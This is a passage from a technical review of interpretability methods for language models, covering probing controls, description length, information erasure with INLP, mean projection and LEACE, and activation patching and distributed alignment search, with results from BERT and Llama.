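The MLP probe also often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural. The linear probe did this much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined two separate cues, a plural-looking ending and being a name, into a single category. If they are right, the plural label came from the probe and not from ELMo.

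Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Individual words are probably easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and the probe can use a word's identity as a shortcut to its part of speech.

If random labels are easier to learn from one layer than from another, accuracy on them depends on the layer as well as the probe, which is a problem for the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe, built by prompting the language model, that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption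 that success on random labels can only be due to the probe. The objection seems right, because a random label that depends on the word is easy to recover from any activation that identifies the word.

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) proposes comparing a probe with a second one trained on labels that are wrong but not random. The paper studies a transformer trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The first probe learns to predict the robot's intermediate states from the model's activations. The second learns to predict the states the robot would have passed through if the commands had different meanings. If these alternative meanings are at least as easy to learn, higher accuracy on the true states must come partly from what the model learned in training.

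The alternative labels have as much structure as the real ones, so comparing against them is fairer than comparing against random tags. But this comparison requires knowing exactly how the training text was produced, and nobody knows that for English. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that it is unclear what English text would look like if "dog" were a different part of speech.

### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe predicts the labels, but not how hard it was to reach that performance. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.01 bits when p is 0.99, 1 bit when p is 0.5, and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01.

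The receiver also needs the probe, and one of their two methods avoids sending it. Sender and receiver agree in advance on how to train a probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression, which costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, per label when there are 45 tags. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. With n labels in total, K possible tags and batches ending at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the total is:

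L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1))

Here p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels, and the sum runs over all batches after the first. A property that the probe learns from a few examples has a short code, because the probe soon predicts the labels well enough that each takes few bits to send. The paper's other method includes the complexity of the probe's weights directly in the code length, and the two methods agreed in the paper's experiments.

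Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a two-hidden-layer MLP probe, a type of probe with poor selectivity. The code lengths below are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

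At layer 0, where each vector depends only on the word itself, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, for a selectivity of −2.6 points. This is expected because a word's random tag never changes with context, but its real tag sometimes does. The real tags still had the shorter code. At layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than six points, but the code for the random tags was more than five times as long.

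Code length changed little across ten probes of different sizes and designs, while comparisons based on accuracy depended on which probe was used. Researchers who measure code length therefore have less reason to search for the probe with the best selectivity.

### Properties the model has no use for

All these checks concern how the probe gets its answers. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy looked at the model's training instead. As Belinkov describes the design, they trained the model on a control dataset in which every example has the same value of z, so z can't help the model choose between outputs. They then trained a probe for z on the finished model.

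Suppose a model learns to classify reviews as positive or negative from past-tense reviews only, so tense is useless for its task. If a probe can distinguish past from present tense in the model's activations on examples of both, the model encodes a property that its training never rewarded.

Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could learn to predict properties that the model's task did not require. A network that turns words into vectors retains much information about those words, whether or not the task requires it. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model needed the property for its task. They built their control datasets for properties of whole sentences, because Hewitt and Liang's random word labels are hard to adapt to such properties. According to Belinkov, control datasets can also be used for properties of single words.

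### Simple probes or powerful ones

Most of this work favours small probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue for the opposite in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). In their view, a probe should estimate the mutual information between a property and an activation, meaning how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property:

I(z; f_l(x)) = H(z) − H(z | f_l(x))

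H(z) is the uncertainty about z, in bits, before seeing the activation, and H(z | f_l(x)) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. No probe can get its average cross-entropy per label below H(z | f_l(x)), so every probe underestimates the mutual information. The best-performing probe gives the closest estimate, and limiting a probe's size only makes the estimate worse.

This argument has an awkward consequence. The model computes f_l(x) from the sentence x and nothing else, so f_l(x) can't hold more information about z than x does. This is the data-processing inequality:

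I(z; f_l(x)) ≤ I(z; x)

If the layer also loses no information, for instance because no two sentences produce the same activations, the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. By this measure, neither BERT nor any other model adds information about the grammar.

They propose comparing representations by information gain instead. A control function c replaces the activation with something simpler, and the gain is the information about z that this loses, I(z; f_l(x)) − I(z; c(f_l(x))). They consider this a better criterion than control tasks. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

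Those who prefer limited probes can answer with V-information, which Xu and colleagues defined in a 2020 paper on usable information under computational constraints. V is a set of permitted decoders, for example all linear probes. H_V is the lowest average cost in bits that any decoder in V can reach, either without the activation or with it:

I_V(f_l(x) → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | f_l(x))

Unlike mutual information, V-information can grow from one layer to the next. Take the toy model again, in which h1 is the number of the subject and h2 the number of the nearest noun, and suppose its four sentences are equally common. Let z be the product h1 × h2, which indicates whether the two nouns match in number. The vector (h1, h2) determines z, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe minimizes its average loss by giving each answer a probability of one half every time, so the V-information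 is zero. If the next layer writes h1 × h2 into a third entry, a linear probe can read it off and the V-information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

The two sides measure different things. Mutual information covers everything an ideal decoder could work out from an activation, and an ideal decoder could work out just as much from the text. V-information is a better measure of what a layer has made easy to read, which is closer to what the rest of the model can use.

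Its weakness is the choice of V. The model's later layers are nonlinear, so they may use information that no linear probe can recover. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this when they trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. After they tuned the probes for selectivity, their best MLP still reached 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the simpler bilinear probe, which suggests that the bilinear probe can't recover some information about sentence structure.

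A very flexible probe carries the opposite risk. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any algorithm a researcher proposes. They advise starting with the simplest probe and being cautious about any property that only an MLP can find. In a second 2020 paper, Pimentel and others suggested reporting accuracy for a range of probe sizes, so that readers can see how much the result depends on size.

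### Encoding is all a probe can show

In the toy model, the always-correct probe for the number of the nearest noun would also pass the checks on the probe itself. If it were trained on random labels for each noun, it would do little better than guessing, because the vector doesn't record which noun was in the sentence. Its selectivity is therefore close to 50 points. It learns the rule from a few examples, so its code is short. But the model still gives h2 a weight of zero when it chooses the verb.

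Better controls can't fix this because, as Belinkov points out, f and g learn separately, and the model's output ŷ plays no part in training or scoring the probe. PERF would stay the same even if the later layers didn't use z at all.

Belinkov's review cites mixed evidence on whether models tend to use the properties that probes read easily. In a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when that property had a short code. Elazar and colleagues, also in 2021, found that removing a property that probes read well did not necessarily harm a model's predictions much. A good probing result is therefore a reason to test by intervention whether the model uses the property, and it can suggest which layer to start with.

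### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Barez and colleagues now recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses, though they also accept them for comparing how strongly different layers encode a property. Their standards for a probing study include a control task, results for all layers, not just the best one, and repeated runs with different random seeds and data splits. They also require an intervention test if the study claims that the model uses the property. A probe used only to detect bad behaviour doesn't need that test, because it doesn't have to explain the behaviour.

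Researchers still use control tasks on current models, but have had to adapt them to properties that have nothing to do with individual words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes take hidden states from the models' step-by-step reasoning and predict whether patching in a given state will recover an answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain.

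One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. Position still predicts the labels as well as before, but differences between states at the same position no longer do. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so they must have picked up something beyond position.

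*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels more thoroughly, using models trained on artificial tasks such as tracking nested brackets or whether a count is odd or even. It gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence. Accuracy on the shuffled labels stayed at the level that position alone allows, about 50% for the odd-or-even task, while accuracy on the real labels was at least 99.97%.

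The gap is much larger than any in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, but this control is less demanding. Its labels come from other sequences, so a probe has no stable link between input and label to learn. Hewitt and Liang kept such a link by giving each word the same random tag every time, to find out how much a probe could memorise. Memorisation matters less for a task with a handful of symbols than for English, which has thousands of words.

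## Removing information and measuring the change in behaviour

To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, researchers can erase the property from the activation at some layer, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. If the model was using the property, its predictions should get worse.

Erasing a property, such as whether a word is plural, is the hard part because a model usually spreads it over many entries of a vector, and those entries also carry other information. Researchers therefore train a probe to predict the property, find the direction the probe uses, and remove the vector's component along that direction.

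### Projecting out one direction

A linear probe for a property with two values computes the score w · h + b from an activation h, and answers "plural" if the score is positive. To blind the probe, researchers subtract some multiple a of w from h, chosen so that nothing along w remains:

w · (h − a w) = 0

Solving for a gives (w · h) / |w|². The edited activation is then

h′ = h − w (w · h) / |w|² = P h, where P = I − w wᵀ / |w|²

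and I is the identity matrix. Take w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1). Then w · h = 4 and |w|² = 2, so a = 2 and h′ = (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1). The probe's score is now b, as it would be for any other sentence after the same treatment. The difference between the two entries is still 2, because the projection changes nothing at right angles to w.

The test works on the toy model of agreement, where h1 is the subject's number, h2 is the nearest noun's number, and the logit difference is 2 × h1. Projecting out (1, 0) sets h1 to zero, so "is" and "are" get equal logits. Projecting out (0, 1) sets h2 to zero, which doesn't affect the logit difference.

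### Properties with more than one direction

Now suppose that both entries hold the subject's number, so that the activation is (+1, +1) for plural subjects and (−1, −1) for singular ones. A probe with w = (1, 0) is always right. Projecting out its direction leaves (0, +1) and (0, −1), and a new probe with w = (0, 1) is also always right. If the model reads the second entry, its behaviour doesn't change. A researcher who stopped after one projection would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use number.

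Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020 to remove bias from models, repeats the step. It trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and stops when the latest probe does little better than always guessing the most frequent label:

h′ = P_k … P_2 P_1 h

If a property has many possible values, the probe has one weight vector for each value, and every round removes all of those directions. Later rounds tend to remove directions that have little to do with the property.

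In the example, projecting out (1, 1) would have removed the information in one step. Mean projection finds this direction without training a probe, by subtracting the average activation for singular subjects from the average for plural ones. If a property has more than two values, mean projection removes one direction per value. LEACE, a method by Belrose and colleagues, also computes its projection directly from labelled activations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) explain in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that LEACE takes more computation than mean projection but comes with a proof that it removes all linear information about the property.

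That guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to compute the projection, and it doesn't extend to nonlinear decoders. In the original toy model, a linear probe can't detect whether the two nouns match in number, so a linear method has nothing to remove, but a later layer that can multiply the two entries will still recover the property perfectly. The projection can also remove information about other properties that lie along the removed directions.

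### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied INLP to test whether BERT uses the information it encodes. They erased six grammatical properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, BERT's input included every word, even the one it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before anything was erased.

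Any damage to an activation can hurt predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions. If this hurt predictions as much as the erasure did, they concluded that there was no evidence that the model used the erased information.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
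| Grammatical relation (dependency label) | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name, if any | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The control matters most in the first row, where INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. Erasing the grammatical relation lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it nearly as much. When BERT had to guess hidden words, the two drops were identical. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much stronger.

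Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for prediction (absolute rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tested only six properties and the baselines differ widely. Always guessing the most frequent label scores 86% for names but 11% for grammatical relations. If probes are ranked by their improvement over that baseline, the same table gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy. That figure isn't reliable either, because properties with many labels have low baselines and also have more directions removed.

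Probes for phrase boundaries beat the baseline by about 25 points, yet erasing the boundary information did not lower BERT's score. The probe for names beat its baseline by only 7 points, but erasing the name information lowered BERT's score by 9 points more than the random control did.

BERT may have used information about phrase boundaries before the last layer. When experimenters hid the target word and erased this information from earlier layers, performance fell most for the middle layers, though only slightly. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced performance most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes identified parts of speech accurately only near the last layer.

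As a second control, the experimenters checked whether the erasure had removed anything besides the property. They attached the correct labels to the erased activations and retrained the output layer, which should restore the original accuracy if only the property had been removed. Accuracy recovered fully or nearly fully for every property except the grammatical relation, where it reached only 74%.

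The errors also fit the claim. With the target word hidden, erasing information about the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, for example "rotate" for "and". A model that had merely become worse at everything would be unlikely to show this pattern.

### Where BERT needs the subject's number

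Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that depends on one property, grammatical number, whereas predicting words in general draws on many. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and tested whether BERT gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then used INLP to erase number from one layer at a time, either at the subject or at the hidden verb.

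| Layer | Accuracy lost, erased at the subject | Accuracy lost, erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 1 point |
| 6 | 22 points | 1 point |
| 7 | 9 points | 0 points |
| 8 | 4 points | 0 points |
| 9 | 0 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 0 points | 29 points |
| 11 | 0 points | 33 points |
| 12 | 0 points | 23 points |

Removing equally many random directions from these layers lowered performance by at most 1 point. BERT therefore depends on the subject's number at the subject's position in early layers and at the verb's position in later layers. A linear probe could read the number from nouns almost perfectly in every layer, so the subject's position still encodes number from layer 9 on, even though BERT no longer uses it there to choose the verb.

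Oddly, erasing number at either position in layer 8 did little. BERT can't have lost the number at that point, since it is needed at the verb's position two layers later. Several positions probably hold it at once, just as each of the two attention heads in the example can produce the plural verb alone.

When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the verb's position to the subject over a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they blocked attention from every word to the subject, it fell by up to 40 points. Much of the information about the subject must therefore reach the verb through other words.

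They also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. A projection learned from verbs did no harm when applied at the subject, and neither did one learned from nouns when applied at the hidden verb. This is a stricter control than removing random directions, because each projection removes something that BERT uses elsewhere.

### How an erasure can mislead

An erased property may survive in a form that linear probes miss. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with no input words masked, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had rebuilt most of what the erasure removed. An unchanged output would therefore have been poor evidence that BERT didn't use parts of speech.

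Erasing a property can also cause the opposite error by damaging properties correlated with it. Suppose researchers want to erase the nearest noun's number from the toy model, but train their probe only on sentences like "The keys are", where h1 always equals h2. The probe may then learn the direction w = (1, 1). Projecting this direction out of (+1, +1) gives (0, 0), and the logit difference falls from +2 to 0. The model appears to use the nearest noun's number, although its weight on h2 is zero.

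Neither control in amnesic probing would catch the mistake on these sentences. Removing a random direction would do less damage on average. Giving back the nearest noun's number would restore the correct verb form, because it is also the subject's number. To catch the mistake, researchers need sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma made this kind of objection in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues summarise it as a worry that most of an intervention's effect may come from damage to correlated properties. They accept that it applies to linear removal but object to using it against all interventions guided by probes. They also point out that the earlier evidence concerned whether someone could retrain a model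 to use an erased property, whereas testing whether a model uses a property leaves its weights fixed.

The third problem is that an erased activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces. In the toy model, h1 is always +1 or −1, but erasure sets it to 0. Suppose the real rule were to write "are" if h1 is above 0.5 and "is" otherwise. After erasure the model would always write "is", so it would get every singular sentence right and every plural one wrong. The measured drop in accuracy would then depend on the proportion of plural sentences in the test.

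### Scoring completeness and side effects

Canby and colleagues tried to measure how well interventions do what researchers intend, using subject-verb agreement in BERT. The interventions were meant to target the subject's grammatical number without affecting that of a different noun just before the verb. To judge the edited activations, Canby and colleagues trained separate validation probes on sentences sampled so that the two nouns' numbers were independent.

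Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changed the target. After a perfect removal, the validation probe should give each of the k possible values the same probability. With δ for half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

completeness = 1 − k / (k − 1) × δ(probe's prediction, equal probabilities)

If the probe still assigns a 90% probability to "plural" after the removal, δ is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. For an intervention that replaces one value with another, completeness is the probability that the probe assigns to the new value.

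The score for side effects compares the validation probe's predictions for the other noun before and after the edit, where 1 means no change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so a method that does nothing scores poorly even though it has no side effects. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does to the subject's number | Completeness | Absence of side effects | Reliability |
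|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | reverses it along INLP's directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | reverses it using an MLP probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, so the directions those probes find can't explain the difference in their results. Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is removal itself. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a sentence whose subject has the opposite number, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so there is no example of what the activation should look like after number is removed.

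The low scores for removal don't mean that two-thirds of the information survived. If the validation probe gave "singular" a probability of 95% for every erased activation, nothing about the original number would remain, but completeness would be only 0.1. Canby and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that the model, like the probe, has never trained on erased activations. If the model also treats them all as singular, the intervention has given it a wrong number instead of none. This defence is fair, but it means the score reflects both leftover information and the probe's errors on unfamiliar activations.

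The ranking also depends on the layer. Gradient-based methods such as FGSM were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two removal methods came last in nearly every layer. The model chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time before any intervention, but applying AlterRep to the last layer made almost all of those choices wrong at most settings. These results come from one model and one task with two binary properties, so the exact scores may not carry over to other cases.

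### Repeating amnesic probing with better erasers

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT for three of the six properties, the only ones they could get the data for. The table shows the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after each edit, compared with 94.1% without any edit. Figures in brackets are the results of removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
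|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so by the original rule there was no evidence that the model used them. This overturned the earlier result for the 45 tags. INLP had to remove 765 directions for the tags in the new run, compared with 585 in the original, and removing that many random directions ruined the model. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to randomness in the training of INLP's probes.

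The newer methods remove only one direction per label, and removing that many random directions does almost nothing. With these methods, all three properties again appear to matter, but much less than before. Erasing the 45 tags caused a loss of 82 points with INLP in the original experiment and 23 with LEACE. For the grammatical relation, the loss shrank from 87 points to 7, which moved it from the largest loss to the second largest. Most of INLP's damage evidently came from the number of directions it removed.

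The new numbers aren't exact either. Erasing the grammatical relation with mean projection reduced the model's performance twice as much as erasing it with LEACE, and the reported results come from a single run. Both methods work from labels and remove whatever varies linearly with them, so neither solves the problem of correlated properties. Both are still clearly better than INLP for this test, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning either method.

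### What a null result permits

If erasing a property leaves the output unchanged, this shows only that the model didn't need the erased form of the property, at that place, for that output on those inputs. To conclude that the model doesn't use the property at all, researchers would also have to rule out nonlinear forms, other positions and other layers. For example, a test of BERT only at the subject's position in layer 9 would find no loss from erasing grammatical number, although BERT depends on it.

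A null result is more informative when the researcher shows that the test could have found an effect. One way is to apply the same procedure, at the same site, to a property the model is known to use there. If removing that property doesn't change the model's behaviour either, the test was too weak.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, includes such a check in a study of a model's further training rather than its output. The model is a one-layer transformer learning to add numbers modulo 97. Truong counts two checkpoints (copies saved during training) as being in the same state if they respond alike to a disturbance as training continues.

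Truong tripled weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, for 200 steps. Training continued from each checkpoint with and without this disturbance on identical data, and Truong compared the test losses after 500 steps. The effect was a stable property of the checkpoint. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the relevant variation, and noise from repeating the continuation accounted for the rest. By 2,000 steps, the share due to checkpoints had fallen to 53%.

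Truong then took 15 measurements of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, these measurements helped predict the response, even after allowing for the size of the weights and the current losses. The correlation between the predicted and actual responses was between 0.33 and 0.46 on runs not used for fitting.

The harder task was to find, for each checkpoint, a partner from another run that would respond the same way. Partners chosen using weight size, losses and the 15 measurements had responses 16.1% closer to the checkpoint's than partners chosen using weight size and losses alone. But when Truong shuffled the part of the measurements that weight size and losses don't predict, 30 of 100 shuffled versions did at least as well as the unshuffled measurements. The measurements contained information about the response, but the test gave no good evidence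 that this information helped match checkpoints across runs.

Truong added an artificial signal of increasing strength to see what the test could detect. The test detected it reliably at a strength of 0.71, while the real measurements scored 0.09 on the same scale. The null result is therefore evidence against a linear signal of about 0.71 or stronger, but it does not rule out weaker or nonlinear ones.

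"Use" has a different meaning here, because the researcher, rather than the network, uses the measurements to match checkpoints. The study doesn't erase anything from the network to see whether training depends on it. It also covers only one small network, which isn't a language model, and nobody has yet replicated the within-run result on independent data.

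## Exchanging activations between inputs to test a hypothesis

Erasing the subject's number leaves an activation that no sentence produces. Researchers can avoid this problem with activation patching, which replaces the activation with one from a run on another sentence.

### Patching one activation at a time

Suppose researchers want to know which parts of a model carry the subject's number to the verb (the scores are invented):

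1. They run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save every activation. The logit difference in favour of "are" is +3. This is the clean run.
2. They run the model on "The key to the cabinet", where the difference is −2. This is the corrupted run, although nothing is wrong with the sentence.
3. They run the second sentence again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one attention head at the last position, with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers continue from there, and the difference comes out at +1.
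4. They repeat step 3 for other heads, layers and positions.

To compare components, they divide the change by the gap between the two original runs:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.6

Patching the head closes 60% of the gap, which is enough to change the model's prediction from "is" to "are". With an effect of 0.3, the difference would have been −0.5 and the prediction would still have been "is". The effect can also exceed 1, or fall below 0 if the patch makes "is" even more likely.

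The effects of separate components do not always add up to 1, and they can depend on the direction of the patch. In the earlier example, either of two heads, A and B, can produce the plural verb alone. Copying either head's plural value into the singular run produces "are", so each head has an effect of 1. Copying A's singular value into the plural run changes nothing, because B still produces the plural verb.

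The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. If a drug prevents strokes, they may ask how much of the benefit comes from lower blood pressure. In the language model, the treatment is the change from "key" to "keys", and the head is the intermediate step. The total effect is 5, and the indirect effect through the head is 3. Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models in a 2020 paper on gender bias. They looked for the neurons and attention heads that carry a stereotype from a word like "nurse" to the choice between "he" and "she".

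Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explain in *MIB* that several groups prefer this kind of intervention because each component only takes a value that it would have on some real input. Experiments that add noise or set a component to a constant lack this advantage. Mueller and colleagues also warn that the choice of the second input largely defines the task. In their example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the second input replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than how it produces the right name.

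### Inserting the carry from another sum

Showing that a component matters doesn't show what information it carries, as Quirke found with clock arithmetic. To test that, researchers write down the algorithm they think the model follows and use it to predict the result of each swap. A swap tested against such a prediction is called an interchange intervention. Geiger, Richardson and Potts presented a paper at the 2020 BlackboxNLP workshop that used the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

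For example, the addition algorithm taught in school has a hidden variable, the carry. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the algorithm writes 2 and carries 1. The tens digits and the carry add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42. If we replace this carry with the one from 13 + 24, which is 0 because 3 + 4 = 7, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the algorithm returns 32.

Researchers then make the same swap in the network by running it on 17 + 25 and replacing the part of the activation that they think holds the carry with its value from the run on 13 + 24. The network should output 32 if the swap changed only the carry, 37 if it copied the whole answer, and 42 if it changed nothing relevant.

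An answer of 32 has a second explanation, though. The answer to 13 + 24 also has a 3 in the tens place, so a swap that moves the tens digit of the answer gives 32 as well. The sum 30 + 47, which *MIB* uses in its own illustration, separates the two:

| What moves into 17 + 25 | From 13 + 24 | From 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the carry | 32 | 32 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 32 | 72 |
| The whole answer | 37 | 77 |
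| Nothing relevant | 42 | 42 |

One correct prediction is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. If the two agree on every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it leaves out most of the network's detail but responds to interventions in the same way.

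A fair test also includes pairs for which the algorithm predicts no change. MIB does this with questions about cities, such as "Paris is on the continent of". Swapping in another city's country should change the answer to a question about the country, but not to one about the continent. In each test, half of the questions are about the swapped attribute and half are about another, so a method that copies everything about the second city fails.

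### Learning which directions to swap

The carry probably doesn't have an attention head or an entry of a vector to itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed from interchange interventions, therefore looks for the direction in the activation that works best when swapped. With h_b for the activation on the first input (the base), h_s for the activation on the second (the source), and a for a direction of length 1, the new activation is:

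h′ = h_b + (h_s · a − h_b · a) a

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) compares this one-direction version with ordinary patching. For example, take a = (0.6, 0.8), h_b = (3, 4) and h_s = (1, −7). The base has the value 5 along a, and the source has −5. The formula subtracts 10a from the base and gives (−3, −4), which has the source's value of −5 along a and keeps the base's value at right angles to a.

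DAS starts with a random direction and keeps the model's weights fixed. For each training pair, it makes the swap, runs the remaining layers and compares the output with the one the hypothesized algorithm predicts. It then adjusts the direction to make the predicted output more likely. If one direction is not enough, DAS learns several at right angles to one another and swaps all of them. After training, researchers measure accuracy on new pairs.

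Unlike a probe, DAS learns from the model's output, so it won't select information that the later layers ignore completely. But the training rewards any direction that produces the predicted output, even if the model never uses that direction when it runs normally.

### Results on the carry and other variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for locating variables such as the carry. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop task that used MIB and had two tracks, one on locating variables and one on circuits. Only one team entered the variables track, submitting two methods that add non-linear functions to DAS. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last column shows the better of the team's two methods.

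| Variable | Swapping the whole activation | DAS | Best shared-task entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in two-digit addition | 35% (45%) | 54% (65%) | 53% (65%) |
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | 46% (68%) | 77% (91%) | 81% (94%) |
| Multiple choice: letter of the answer | 77% (100%) | 94% (100%) | 95% (100%) |
| Continent of a city | 53% (62%) | 75% (83%) | 84% (89%) |
| Country of a city | 47% (53%) | 58% (64%) | 70% (79%) |
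| Language of a city | 47% (57%) | 63% (70%) | 72% (79%) |

In the multiple-choice test, the hypothesis is that the model first works out which of four choices is right and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question labels its choices A, B, C and D, and the fourth is right. The source question labels its choices Q, R, S and T, and the second is right. Copying the position of the right choice from the source question into the base question should make the model answer B, while copying the letter should make it answer R. DAS could separate the position from the letter in many layers.

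The 100% for the letter is weaker evidence than the result for the position. The activation at the last layer and token position determines the next token, so swapping all of it is bound to succeed. DAS could also swap half of all directions for the letter, but only 16 for the position and the carry. With 16 directions, DAS got 91% for the position at the best layer, whereas swapping the whole activation got 68%.

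The result for the carry is even weaker than it looks in the table. In half of MIB's pairs, the carry changes but much of the answer stays the same, as with 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Inserting the second carry into the first sum should give 82, but so would copying the second answer. The other half of the pairs are random. A swap that copied the whole answer would pass the tests in the first half and fail almost all the random ones, scoring about 50%. A swap that did nothing would score about 25%, since two random sums have the same carry about half the time. An average of 54% is barely better than copying the answer would score.

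An appendix to *MIB* provides similar evidence. On pairs of the first kind, the carry seemed to appear in Llama's middle layers at the last token, but on random pairs the swaps failed completely. The appendix concludes that DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer rather than the carry, the same confusion that is possible with 13 + 24.

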